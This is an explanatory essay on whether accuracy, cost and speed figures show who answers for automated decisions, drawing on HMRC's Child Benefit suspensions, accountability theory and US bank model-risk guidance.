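# Do performance metrics show who is accountable for automated decisions in banks, hospitals and public agencies?

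## What performance metrics measure and what accountability means

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person or case, or produces a score or recommendation on which the decision is based. Banks use these systems to grant or refuse loans, hospitals to rank patients, and public agencies to check benefit claims. The institutions mostly judge them by performance metrics, numbers that describe how well, how cheaply or how fast a system processes cases. Accountability concerns who has to explain and justify a decision, who may question that explanation, and what consequences the decision-maker can face. People outside an institution can often see only the metrics, so it matters how much these show about who is accountable for a decision.

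In August 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, which also pays Child Benefit, began a large check of claimants against Home Office travel records. It wanted to find families who had moved abroad and kept claiming. Suppose a parent from Belfast flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through Ireland, crossing the land border. The records would show a departure but no return, so the parent would appear to have emigrated. HMRC would suspend the payment at once and send a letter asking for proof of residence. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) lists this route among the ways eligible claimants ended up in the check. Others had cancelled a trip shortly before travelling.

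HMRC's managers watched the number of compliant and non-compliant claims and the losses prevented, and had a forecast from a 2024 pilot of about £14 saved for every £1 spent. The parent in Belfast needed to know which official had stopped the payment and on what evidence, who could restart it and how soon, and where to take the case if HMRC said no. HMRC could not calculate an average time for reinstating payments, even for the auditors. New Zealand's social development ministry had a similar gap in its figures. The Otago Daily Times' *Another bungle over benefits* reported in August 2026 that the ministry had wrongly suspended benefits after delays in processing a new mandatory review. The ministry could not say how many people this affected, or for how long, because the information was held in individual client files.

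### How much of the decision the software makes

HMRC told the auditors that it had not used automated decision-making. The data match only supplied the names, and staff suspended the payments and weighed the evidence before ending a claim. The data match still counts as an automated decision system under the broad definition above, because the decision relied on its output.

At one end, a bank settles a loan application with a credit score and a cutoff. Brookings' *Why AI is just automation* describes how bankers could previously lend to promising applicants who missed the formal criteria. This freedom often favoured the well connected, and automation moved that authority to the underwriting department. Near the other end, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that picks out Universal Credit claims for review. The department has promised that its staff will always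 make the decisions on those claims, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. Many arrangements fall in between. A reviewer is an employee who checks a system's output, before or after it takes effect. If a reviewer must approve each output before it takes effect, the arrangement has a human in the loop.

Having a reviewer is not enough, because the reviewer also needs decision control, the practical ability to change or refuse an output before it takes effect, given the person's information, time and authority. In HMRC's pilot, experienced staff first looked up each match in the payroll tax system and dropped the case if they found a continuing UK job. For the 2025 rollout, HMRC had to use temporary staff, judged the payroll check too complicated for them, and moved it to the end of the process. In the week of 20 October alone, it opened 5,240 new enquiries.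 Staff still made the decision to suspend payments, but with less information. When HMRC brought back a simplified payroll check, it restored 5,327 payments, or 22% of the matches under investigation. HMRC noted that this check was less robust than the original and favoured claimants, so the figure is only a rough guide to how many suspensions a better informed reviewer could have stopped.

### The metrics and their formulas

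To illustrate the usual metrics, suppose an agency receives 10,000 benefit claims, 9,000 from people entitled to the benefit and 1,000 from people who are not. The system refuses 1,100 claims and approves the rest.

| | No right to the benefit | Right to the benefit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 850 | 250 | 1,100 |
| Approved | 150 | 8,750 | 8,900 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

The 250 are wrongful refusals, meaning the people refused had a right to approval. Suppose also that the agency spends £60,000 processing the claims and that half the claims take three minutes or less.

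| Metric | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct decisions ÷ all decisions | 9,600 ÷ 10,000 = 96% |
| Precision of refusals | correct refusals ÷ all refusals | 850 ÷ 1,100 = 77% |
| Wrongful refusal rate | wrongful refusals ÷ all claimants with a right to the benefit | 250 ÷ 9,000 = 2.8% |
| Cost per case | total processing cost ÷ number of cases | £60,000 ÷ 10,000 = £6 |
| Median processing time | middle value of all processing times in order | 3 minutes |

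Accuracy is 96%, yet nearly one refusal in four is wrong. Accuracy can be this high because nine claims in ten deserve approval, so software that approved every claim would be 90% accurate. Accuracy also counts wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals equally. If the system wrongly refused only 150 people and wrongly approved 250, its accuracy would still be 96%, but 100 more eligible families would be paid.

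The choice of denominator matters as much as the choice of metric. The same 250 people are 2.8% of those entitled to the benefit and 23% of those the system refused, and an agency could truthfully publish either number. In a real case, HMRC's pilot found 2,245 ineligible claims, which were 61% of the enquiries it opened but 54% of the matches it investigated, because the payroll check had removed some matches before any enquiry began. For the 2025 rollout, the National Audit Office reported that HMRC confirmed 38% of matches as ineligible. Another 59% were either eligible or removed by the payroll check.

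A low figure of this kind does not by itself show that a system is bad. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group that IBTimes UK cites, found that only 21% of Universal Credit reviews identify a payment error. How much that matters depends on what happens to families in the other 79% of reviews, because suspending a payment does much more harm than asking a question. HMRC had treated the 61% from its pilot as support for suspending payments first and asking questions afterwards.

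Cost and time metrics also leave things out. The £6 in the example excludes whatever the 250 families spend on phone calls, documents and borrowed money. It may also exclude some of the agency's own costs. HMRC handled over 22,500 calls from claimants during the first rollout, and when the auditors reported, HMRC had not yet worked out the revised costs of running the scheme and fixing the problems. The agency's median processing time would hardly change even if all 1,100 refused claimants waited six months for an appeal, because there are too few of them.

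### Where the count of wrongful refusals comes from

The example stipulates who had a right to the benefit. A real agency has to investigate to find out, because a wrongful refusal looks like any other refusal in its everyday records. Appeals are one source of this information. The appeal reversal rate, which is the share of appealed decisions that change on appeal, is easy to compute but covers only the people who appealed.

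American unemployment insurance uses a better method, described in the U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description*. Every week each state draws a random sample of its denied claims, and trained investigators reconstruct each decision from data they verify themselves. States sample 150 cases for each of three types of denial, which are those based on past earnings, those based on how the worker left the job, and all others. Investigators examine only the issue on which the state denied the claim. In the 2024 figures, they completed about 98% of valid cases but did not interview the claimant in 41 to 56% of them, depending on the type of denial.

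*Workers Denied* (2025), by NELP, an American group that campaigns for workers, draws on this programme and reports that between 9 and 19% of all denials over the past ten years were improper. The figure covers the states' decisions whether or not software played a part in them. The definition also includes some underpayments, and the Department of Labor calculates an adjusted rate that leaves out errors the state was already correcting. Still, random re-investigation can cover people who never complained, while appeals cannot.

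Besides measuring error rates, the programme has investigators record the cause of each improper denial and the party responsible. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Performance Management* page lists a table of improper denials by responsibility. Such statistics can show something about who is at fault, but only at the level of parties, such as the agency or the employer. A worker who reads that the agency caused a certain share of errors still does not learn which official to write to.

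### Accountability as a relation

Much of the writing on accountability for algorithms borrows its definition from Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration. His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) treats accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an auditor, an ombudsman, a professional tribunal or, less formally, a newspaper.

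A press release does not meet this definition, because it is not addressed to anyone in particular who can respond. Scholars have disputed whether the definition should include its last element, consequences. Bovens includes it because the possibility of consequences distinguishes accountability from merely providing information. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries can secure redress even though they cannot formally punish anyone.

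By this test, HMRC as an organisation did answer for its suspensions. Its Accounting Officer wrote to the chair of the Treasury Committee in November 2025, acknowledging the effect on claimants and setting out remedies. The National Audit Office investigated and criticised the rollout. HMRC apologised, changed the process and, by April 2026, had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 claimants. Numbers helped, because a rise in calls from claimants alerted HMRC in mid-October and the auditors calculated their 38% figure from HMRC's own data. But the number of complaints about Child Benefit as a whole did not increase, so a manager who watched only that number would have seen nothing wrong.

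It is harder to tell which person answered for a decision. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. So many people handle a decision that an outsider cannot tell who contributed what. A forum can hold the organisation to account as a body, make its head answer for everyone, hold any member answerable for the whole, or judge each official on their own contribution. Bovens thinks the last option is the most morally defensible, but it also depends most on knowing who did what.

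Johnson (2022), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making*, criticizes the definition for describing existing practices, in which both sides accept that the actor owes an explanation. A company that denies owing one would then seem to fall outside accountability, when it is really defying it. She therefore treats accountability as a social practice that public demands can help to create. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) similarly adds the public to the actor and the forum, often with a court as arbiter. Both changes matter to a refused claimant, who can demand reasons but usually needs a forum with some power to make anyone give them.

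### Responsibility, liability, transparency and control

People often use "accountability" and "responsibility" interchangeably in everyday speech. Responsibility concerns who brought something about and deserves praise or blame for it. Philosophers disagree about whether accountability requires responsibility. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, reports a prominent view that it does, and a rival view that a person can be accountable for what a subordinate, a pet or a machine did. The rival view suits institutions that use software because it lets a department head answer for an output that no individual chose.

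According to a Brookings article, responsibility for an automated decision lies with the people who wrote the rule or accepted it for use, and "the computer decided" is a fallacy. The article describes how the Stanford hospital system used a points formula in early 2021 to allocate scarce COVID-19 vaccines. The formula gave far more weight to the risk of dying once infected than to the risk of infection, and only five of 1,300 resident doctors got a place in the first group. After people raised this with the team in charge, a review added two more.

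Legal liability is narrower than either. It is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty. It is only one possible consequence, and a court can impose it on an organisation without identifying the employee at fault. A parliamentary committee can also question an official closely even if the official is not legally liable.

Transparency means that information is available. Bovens regards it as necessary for accountability but not sufficient, since nobody in particular has to examine what the institution discloses. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) reports the same view of explainability, the ability to say how a model reached its output.

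A person can control automated decisions without being accountable for them, or be accountable without having control. A programmer who sets a threshold may control thousands of outcomes and never meet a claimant or a judge. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) gives the hypothetical example of a public servant who hires staff using ranking software she does not understand. The public can demand an answer from her, but she cannot explain the ranking. The paper argues that if the public has no claim on the developer either, it gets answerability only in form.

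### What the record of a decision has to contain

Lechterman names two conditions for accountability to work. The parties must broadly agree on who owes an account to whom, for what and by which standards, and the person who owes the account must be able to give it. Applied to a single refusal or suspension, the conditions call for at least five facts on record:

- Who decided. This includes the employee who acted on the case and the decision owner, an identified person with the authority to make, change or stop the decision and the duty to answer for it. HMRC had staff who suspended payments but no Senior Responsible Owner for the scheme as a whole.
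- With what authority. For the suspensions, HMRC pointed to its discretion under Child Benefit law. The choice to drop the early payroll check came from a workshop of operational, analytical and policy staff in May 2025, and HMRC's internal auditors later concluded that people at the wrong level had made it.
- On what reasons, including the data. The travel records in the rollout reached back five years instead of the pilot's twelve months. HMRC had not planned this and noticed only after the rollout had begun.
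- Who could have changed the outcome before it took effect. A name is not enough here. The record also has to show what the reviewer could see, how much time the reviewer had, and whether the rules allowed a refusal.
- To whom the person can appeal. A Child Benefit claimant can ask HMRC for a Mandatory Reconsideration, in which it looks at its own decision again, and can appeal after that. By April 2026 HMRC had reopened 507 cases from the rollout in which it had first found the claim ineligible and the claimant had asked for reconsideration.

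The software's logs can supply only some of these facts. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes records from a system, which show what it did, from records about a system, which cover how an institution commissioned, built, tested and monitored it. A log can show that a match arrived on a given date and that a clerk suspended the payment, but meeting minutes, approvals and risk assessments are needed to show who removed the check that would have spared the claimant.

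Keeping these records also creates problems. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 practitioners and found tension between what their organisations and outside bodies wanted recorded, along with some resistance from employees. They also warn that recording how people use a system raises surveillance and privacy concerns. A log detailed enough to show whether a reviewer had real control over a decision will also show the reviewer's employer how that person spent the working day.

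## Can a performance figure show who answers for a decision?

Two agencies could both finish the year with the figures from the benefit example: 10,000 claims, 96% accuracy, a cost of £6 per claim and a median processing time of three minutes. At Agency A, a named officer sees every refusal before it takes effect and can reverse it. If she lets a refusal stand, she has to defend it before an appeal panel. At Agency B, the software's refusals are final, and nobody has a duty to justify them. The staff who answer the phone can read a refusal out to the claimant but can't change it.

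### The argument from identical figures

The agencies could easily arrive at the same numbers. Suppose Agency A's software refuses 1,150 claims, 300 of them wrongly, and the officer reverses 50 of the wrongful refusals. That leaves 1,100 refusals, of which 250 are wrong. Agency B has bought slightly better software, which produces the same 1,100 refusals without help. The better software costs more, and Agency A spends the difference on its officer. The claims she checks take longer, but nearly nine in ten claims never reach her, so the median can stay at three minutes. The argument then runs as follows:

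1. The agencies have the same accuracy, cost and speed.
2. They differ in who can change a refusal and who must defend it.
3. If the figures settled who answers for a refusal, agencies with the same figures would have the same arrangement.
4. So the figures do not settle it.

A mathematical function gives only one output for each input, so no function can turn the same three numbers into "the officer" for Agency A and "nobody" for Agency B. Adding decimal places, precision or the wrongful refusal rate would not help, because both agencies have the same number of claims in every cell of the table. The argument holds as long as two such agencies are possible, even if no real pair is found.

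It covers only figures calculated from final decisions, costs and times, though. A count of reversals would distinguish the agencies, with 50 at Agency A and none at Agency B. But the count could also be zero if an officer had full authority to reverse refusals and never used it. And 50 reversals show that someone could change a refusal, but not who she is or whether she has to defend the refusals she upheld.

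Good performance figures and accountability may still tend to occur together. Suppose that 50 of 100 agencies have an officer like Agency A's, and that 40 of those 50 reach 96% accuracy, compared with 20 of the other 50. An agency known to have reached 96% then has a two-thirds chance (40 in 60) of having such an officer, compared with one half for all agencies. That is useful for deciding which agencies to inspect first, but a claimant who relied on the figure to assume that an agency had such an officer would be wrong one time in three. Calculating these chances also requires first visiting agencies to find out who can reverse a refusal.

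The correlation between a system's accuracy and having an officer who answers for its decisions could go either way. An officer who hears complaints may learn what causes the errors and get the software fixed, which would raise accuracy. But *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes a paradox in which better performance makes institutions more willing to delegate to a system and makes the system harder for anyone to question. High accuracy could therefore accompany weak control. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) cites a synthesis of experiments in which people working with AI did no better on average than whichever of the two performed better alone, so adding an officer might not raise accuracy. None of these works measures the correlation across real agencies.

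Knowing who answers for a decision also does not show whether the decision is right. Hill points out that a well-documented approval can rest on poor evidence. Agency A's claimants know whom to ask about a refusal, but 250 of the refusals are still wrong.

### How organisations lose track of who answers

An agency can end up like Agency B without anyone choosing that. One cause is the problem of many hands, which the American political theorist Dennis Thompson described in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). The usual solutions are to blame whoever is at the top or to blame everyone together, and Thompson argued that both distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each person's acts or omissions helped cause the outcome, and whether that person acted under compulsion or in ignorance.

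Whether we can find someone responsible for an outcome depends on how we describe it. Thompson's later article, *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), uses the example of an oil spill. If the outcome is described as "environmental harm", there may be no individual who caused it. If it is described as the failure to take the usual safety precautions when drilling the well, investigators have a much better chance of finding someone responsible. A performance figure, such as a wrongful refusal rate of 2.8%, is the general kind of description. No individual caused that rate, although particular people at HMRC decided to move the payroll check.

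In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computers and added three more barriers to accountability. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), who include Nissenbaum, list them as "bugs", which developers can excuse as unavoidable; the computer as scapegoat, blamed as if it were a moral actor; and ownership of software without liability for what it does. A published error rate could make it easier to excuse bugs as unavoidable. Once an agency expects to refuse 250 people wrongly each year, it can treat each wrong refusal as part of the normal running of the system instead of a mistake that someone has to explain.

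Lechterman separates two versions of the many-hands problem. In the first, the participants failed to record what they did, and better records would help. In the second, the chain of datasets, software components and people is so long or tangled that nobody could in practice work out what each contributed. Most of what went wrong in HMRC's rollout looks like the first, since the auditors could reconstruct the main decisions from documents.

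Unlike the many-hands problem, where there are too many candidates for blame, the responsibility gap arises when no one meets the conditions for it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for machines that learn after their makers have finished with them. According to Johnson, early writers on the gap argued that the people who created such algorithms could not be held accountable because they could not understand how the algorithms reached their results. The gap doesn't arise for a simple comparison of travel records with benefit claims, whose workings anyone can follow. It also matters less if people can be accountable for things they are not to blame for.

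When a system fails, the blame sometimes falls on the human operator nearest to it, even if someone else had effective control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Experimenters have since tested whether onlookers assign blame this way. If Agency A's officer had only ten seconds for each refusal, her name on the file would shield the people who set her workload from blame.

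An essay on AIhub, a website about AI research, adds that the people in the crumple zone also prevent failures, and that the AI gets the credit for the resulting reliability. Performance metrics can misplace credit in this way. Agency A's software was right in 95.5% of cases, and the officer's 50 corrections raised the total to 96%. Anyone who reads the 96% as the software's accuracy might conclude that the agency doesn't need the officer.

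The British writer Dan Davies describes the opposite case in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024). He uses the term "accountability sink" for an arrangement that hands a decision to a rule or procedure, so that the person facing the public cannot change it and complaints do not reach anyone who can. Agency B's phone line is an accountability sink, yet it might answer every call within a minute and have an excellent customer service record. Similarly, *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter in a book on fairness in machine learning, draws on Nissenbaum to argue that software disperses accountability because nobody seems to have made the decision.

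### Tracking and tracing

These theories describe how control over a decision can become separated from answerability for it. In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft, proposed conditions for keeping the two together in their work on meaningful human control, an idea from the debate over autonomous weapons. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, explain that the two philosophers started from an older theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people are responsible for an act if the process that produced it is their own and responds to reasons, including reasons against acting.

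For machines, these two conditions are called tracking and tracing. Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. Tracing requires that at least one person who helps design or operate the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

The case of the parent from Belfast who flew out and came home across the land border shows how the two agencies differ on tracking. If the parent can show a letter from the children's school, Agency A's officer can take it into account and reverse the refusal. Agency B's software has nowhere to enter the letter, so its decision cannot respond to the one fact that matters. Accuracy gives some evidence about tracking, because software that ignored most relevant facts would usually make more mistakes. But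 the evidence is weak, because the software that approves every claim reaches 90% accuracy without responding to any facts.

Accuracy does not help with tracing in this way. Agency A passes if its officer understands the software's weaknesses and fails if she sees only a score, although her authority is the same in both cases. Agency B might also pass if the executive who chose the software and set its threshold understood how it would affect people with unusual travel records and accepted responsibility for that. Agency B would still have no appeal panel and no one with a duty to explain a refusal. Meaningful human control therefore differs from accountability in Bovens's sense, which also requires a forum. Liu and Xu call the idea more of a philosophy of control than a specific theory, and note that its users still disagree about how to put it into practice.

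### Approval by someone who lacks the reasons

Hill's account, published in September 2026, concerns executives who do have the authority to decide. An analyst writes a careful assessment, an AI system summarises it, a manager turns the summary into a briefing, and an executive approves the recommendation. In Hill's example, the analysis finds with moderate confidence that option A performs best if demand stays above a certain level and a certain supplier remains available. The executive is told that option A is optimal, even though each step reasonably summarised the one before. Hill calls the loss of such conditions qualification attrition. The formation-authorisation gap is the resulting difference between the grounds that matter for the decision and those the executive can see, understand and challenge.

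In the same way, performance metrics can become separated from the conditions they depend on. Hill does not discuss HMRC, but his description fits HMRC's 61% figure well, because that figure depended on an early payroll check that the rollout left out.

Hill's remedy is "authorisation with answerability", which connects a decision to an identifiable authority, reasons that others can inspect, an effective power to intervene, and a forum entitled to demand an account. The person who signs must know about the important uncertainties and be able to alter, limit or refuse the action, so a signature alone is not enough. Hill predicts that giving approvers better access to the grounds for a decision, while preserving their power to intervene, will improve accountability more than adding another nominal approval. His article synthesises existing literature and does not test this prediction, which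 he says would be weakened if nominal sign-off did just as well on independent measures of accountability.

Hill says an executive may already have exercised authority over routine automated decisions by approving the objectives, thresholds and permissions. He does not require the executive to inspect every output. Agency B could therefore argue that its director answers for the refusal policy as a whole, even if nobody answers for individual refusals.

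### The case for accountability by results

Defenders of performance metrics can reasonably argue that a published error rate is itself an account of how an agency has behaved. A claimant with a good case gains more from a correct decision than from knowing who made a wrong one, and a named officer can be persuasive but mistaken. A properly measured error rate covers people who never complained, and it is harder to dismiss than a single bad case. A parliament or regulator can set a limit on wrongful refusals in advance, ask the agency to explain any breach, and cut its budget or dismiss its director.

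Some harms also show up only in such figures. Engin and colleagues give the example of a welfare system that lets people contest individual decisions but disadvantages a particular group over many decisions. Agency A's officer, who works through refusals one at a time, might never notice this pattern, but Agency B could find it if it checks its results by group every month.

But the argument from identical figures also applies to published error rates. Suppose two more agencies publish the same rate. One sends it to an auditor who can question the director and recommend her dismissal, and the other puts it on a website. Both disclose their results, but only the first is accountable for them, because it faces a forum, in this case the auditor.

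Accountability also depends on whom the decision-maker answers to. Lechterman cites Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane's finding that the World Bank was remarkably accountable to the governments that authorise it but remarkably unaccountable to the people its decisions affect. An agency could satisfy its finance ministry with a low error rate while the 250 people it wrongly refused have nobody to appeal to.

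#### Does there have to be a person behind each decision?

Defenders of accountability by results can reply that the institution as a whole should answer for the decision. Johnson quotes a principle from the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, that institutions should be responsible for their algorithms' decisions even when they cannot explain in detail how the algorithms work. Thompson reports two claimed advantages of holding only the organisation responsible: it avoids blaming individuals unfairly, and it targets the party most able to pay compensation and make reforms. Ben Green similarly proposes shifting oversight from individual reviewers to institutions.

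Thompson accepts that organisations should face sanctions, but objects to holding them alone responsible. Doing so makes all their members equally to blame or excuses them all, whatever each of them did. His example is the commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001. It deliberately avoided blaming individuals and listed a "failure of imagination" among the causes. Thompson argues that this left reformers unable to tell which roles they needed to redesign. Similarly, if an agency reports only a rise in wrongful refusals, its reformers cannot tell which roles to change.

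Thompson's solution is to appoint overseers, specific people who must monitor how the organisation is set up and make or recommend changes. If they neglect this duty, everyone knows whom to blame, even when many people contributed to the failure. This concedes a good deal to those who defend judging systems by their results, because it requires a named person to answer for the system but not for every decision. Thompson developed the idea from rare disasters, so it is less certain how well it would work for thousands of routine refusals.

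Engin and colleagues think that for some decisions it is not enough for someone to answer for the system, and that a human must also take part in deciding. These decisions involve fundamental rights, coercive power, irreversible consequences, or moral judgement that nobody can fully specify in advance. One of their examples is a single welfare decision. They argue that the people who wrote a rule have not really decided a case they never foresaw. This argument does not depend on whether people make better decisions, which they leave open.

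*When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes such a case. An American system for allocating home care asked whether the applicant had any foot problems, and an assessor recorded none because the applicant was an amputee. A director who answers for the whole policy may not hear about that applicant for years, but someone with authority over the individual case could correct the error the same day. For an agency of this size, the requirement would take a modest amount of time, about 183 hours a year for 1,100 refusals at ten minutes each. A system that refuses millions of people would need a great many officers, and the pressure to hurry them would bring back the moral crumple zone.

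This suggests splitting the responsibility between two people. A director can answer for thresholds, error rates and patterns across groups, for which aggregate figures are essential, while someone else must be able to reopen unusual cases. Agency B's defence doesn't meet the second requirement, and it meets the first only if its director answers to a forum.

#### Are recorded models easier to audit than people?

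Engin and colleagues think the strongest objection to their position is that well-designed algorithms can be more consistent than the bureaucracies they replace, and easier to inspect and contest. They associate this objection with Cary Coglianese and David Lehr and with Jon Kleinberg and his colleagues. A caseworker who refused a claim may not remember why, and may not have known the real reason at the time. If the agency has kept the model and its data, an auditor can rerun the claim with one fact changed and see whether the result changes. She can do this for thousands of claims, which no one could do with a caseworker.

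Building software can also force institutions to be explicit about what they want. The fairness chapter cites research by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang, who found that American housing authorities gave veterans priority over households with especially heavy rents, although helping those households seemed closer to the basic purpose of housing assistance. The authorities rarely stated their reasons, which were hard to recover afterwards. To build a predictive model, they would have had to agree on exactly what it should predict.

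These advantages are real, and they make the objection persuasive against anyone who thinks human discretion is transparent. But the chapter argues that a recorded model should be compared with a caseworker who has to give reasons and whose decision someone can overturn, not with an individual's mind. Large institutions already had formal rules, duties to give reasons and opportunities to challenge decisions, because people are inscrutable and make mistakes.

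Engin and colleagues accept that consistency and ease of inspection are gains, but reply that "they improve what a system does, not who answers for it". A health care algorithm discussed in the chapter shows why the distinction matters. It was supposed to find the patients who would benefit most from extra care, but it predicted their health care costs instead of their needs. It therefore underestimated how much Black patients would benefit, because equally sick Black patients had cost less to treat. Researchers could establish all this by examining the algorithm and its results, but not whether the developers had mistaken cost for need or the health system simply wanted to cut costs, because the code would be identical either way. To find out, someone would have to know who chose the target and have the authority to make them explain the choice.

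## What banks and hospitals say they measure

Agencies A and B are invented, but real institutions also describe how they check their automated decisions. Since at least 1997, US bank supervisors have published guidance on what banks should track in their credit models. US hospitals and UK financial firms have answered official surveys about their systems. The guidance and surveys cover accuracy, cost and speed, as well as who is responsible, though usually for the software rather than for what happens to a particular applicant or patient.

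### What American supervisors ask banks to check

Model risk management is the set of policies a bank uses to test, monitor and govern its quantitative models. In April 2026 three American supervisors, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, issued new guidance on it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7, which dated from 2011. The supervisors expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

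Much of it concerns validation, which means checking that a model performs as expected and finding its limits. One part is outcomes analysis, in which the bank compares a model's outputs with what later happened. If a credit model predicted that 5% of a group of borrowers would default and 9% did, the bank would have reason to recalibrate or rebuild the model. Another part is ongoing monitoring, in which the bank checks whether the model still works as products, customers and markets change. Validators also examine the model's design, assumptions and choice of data.

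Outcomes analysis works much less well for applicants a bank refuses, because the bank can't see whether they would have repaid. The American unemployment insurance programme avoids this problem by investigating a random sample of denied claims again. To get similar evidence, a bank would have to lend to some applicants it normally refuses, or find out how they did with other lenders. Otherwise it may have very little data on which refusals were mistakes, even if its data on bad loans is excellent.

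#### Whose losses count as model risk

The 2026 guidance defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences" associated with models. The older definition, in the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), covered "adverse consequences" and gave financial loss, poor business decisions and damage to the bank's reputation as examples. Although those examples are all harms to the bank, the older definition left more room for harm to customers than the new one does. The Federal Reserve had also announced in June 2025 that its examiners would stop considering reputational risk, which was one way a customer's bad experience could become a supervisor's concern.

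Suppose a bank earns $200 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $6,000 on one that defaults. An applicant with a 4% chance of default would cost the bank $48 on average, because 96% of $200 is $192 and 4% of $6,000 is $240. The bank therefore refuses such applicants, although 24 out of 25 would have repaid. Nobody has a right to a bank loan, so these are not wrongful refusals in the sense used for benefits, and the model worked as the bank wanted. But the 24 may still want to know who chose the cutoff and whether anyone could have looked at their case more closely. Outcomes analysis could confirm that the 4% estimate was right, but it would not provide that information.

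American law also protects some of these applicants by barring lenders from discriminating by race, sex, religion and several other characteristics. Supervisors can act against a bank that breaks the law, regardless of its model risk policies.

Bank supervisors warn that even a sound model with accurate outputs can carry high risk if a bank misapplies it. HMRC's Child Benefit check went wrong in a similar way when HMRC dropped the pilot's early payroll check from the rollout.

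#### Effective challenge and named individuals

The part of the guidance closest to accountability is "effective challenge", the supervisors' term for critical analysis of a model by objective experts who bring about changes to it. These experts need to understand the model, be independent enough to stay objective, and have enough standing in the organisation to get it changed. A junior analyst who finds a serious flaw but can't persuade anyone to fix it does not meet this standard.

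The full 2011 text (OCC, 2011) suggested that a bank could show such influence by pointing to instances in which validation had led it to change a model or how it used one. It also said that risk-control staff should have the authority to restrict the use of models, and suggested that banks tie validators' pay to the quality of their reviews. A record of changes prompted by validation is better evidence of control than an accuracy figure, because it shows that someone questioned the model and that the bank had to respond.

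In Bovens's terms, the validators come close to being a forum to which the people who build and run the model must answer. They can ask questions and pass judgement, and under the 2011 arrangement control staff could impose a consequence by limiting the model's use. But the validators work inside the bank and assess the model, and a refused applicant cannot bring a case to them.

The 2011 text was also more specific than the 2026 guidance about who answers for a model. It gave a "model owner" in the business unit "ultimate accountability for model use and performance" within the bank's policies, and described the board of directors as ultimately responsible for the framework. It advised banks to keep an inventory of their models, naming the people responsible for development and validation. In the 2026 guidance, the Federal Reserve says it is good practice to "delineate the individual(s)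 responsible for key activities throughout the model lifecycle", from development to ongoing monitoring. The governance section mentions neither a model owner nor the board, and says only that an inventory should contain enough information to understand the risks.

A model owner is responsible for how the bank uses a model as well as how it performs so, like a decision owner, could reasonably have to justify a cutoff that refuses 24 people who would repay. But the role doesn't include the power to reopen an individual application. The people responsible for development, validation and monitoring are even further from individual cases. A bank could name all of these people and still give its branch staff no more power than the people who answer Agency B's phones.

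#### What falls outside the guidance

The 2026 guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to produce estimates. The supervisors exclude simple arithmetic and rule-based software without such theory behind it. They also exclude generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which can carry out a series of actions by itself, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving".

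A statistical credit score is therefore covered, while a fixed rule that rejects everyone with a bankruptcy in the past two years probably isn't. Yet both are automated decision systems, and the fixed rule may give a bank employee less room for judgement than the score does. An AI agent that closed suspicious accounts would also fall outside the guidance. The supervisors still expect banks to use their general risk management to determine controls for anything the guidance leaves out. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, added that the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems.

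The guidance is also voluntary, in that supervisors say they will not criticise a bank merely for not complying with it. This follows a federal regulation, reproduced by CustomsMobile, which stops OCC examiners from criticising a bank or taking enforcement action for "non-compliance" with guidance, although they may cite guidance as an example of sound practice. Supervisors can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe or unsound practices. So an examiner could object to confused responsibilities that endangered the bank, but not simply to the bank's failure to name anyone responsible.

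### Overrides as a fault in the model or the staff

A loan officer overrides the model by approving someone it would refuse or refusing someone it would approve. Overrides are the most direct evidence in a bank's files that an employee had decision control. American bank supervisors were interested in overrides for decades, but mainly for reasons other than establishing who had that control.

The OCC's bulletin *Credit Scoring Models* (1997) presented credit scoring as a fast and cheap way to make sound decisions. It listed inconsistent use of a model, such as "excessive overrides", among the bad practices that examiners had found. In a news release about the bulletin, the OCC (1997) warned that excessive overrides could undermine a model's integrity.

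The bulletin's appendix sorted overrides by reason. A policy override follows a special rule that management has set for certain applications. An informational override uses information that the model doesn't include, such as the applicant's large deposits at the bank. An intuitive override relies on "gut feeling". The OCC wanted banks to set a maximum override rate, report every override by reason and phase out the kinds that did not prove effective. It accepted that rates could rise temporarily while a bank moved from human judgement to an automated system. It also recognised that overrides might show that the model was missing something important.

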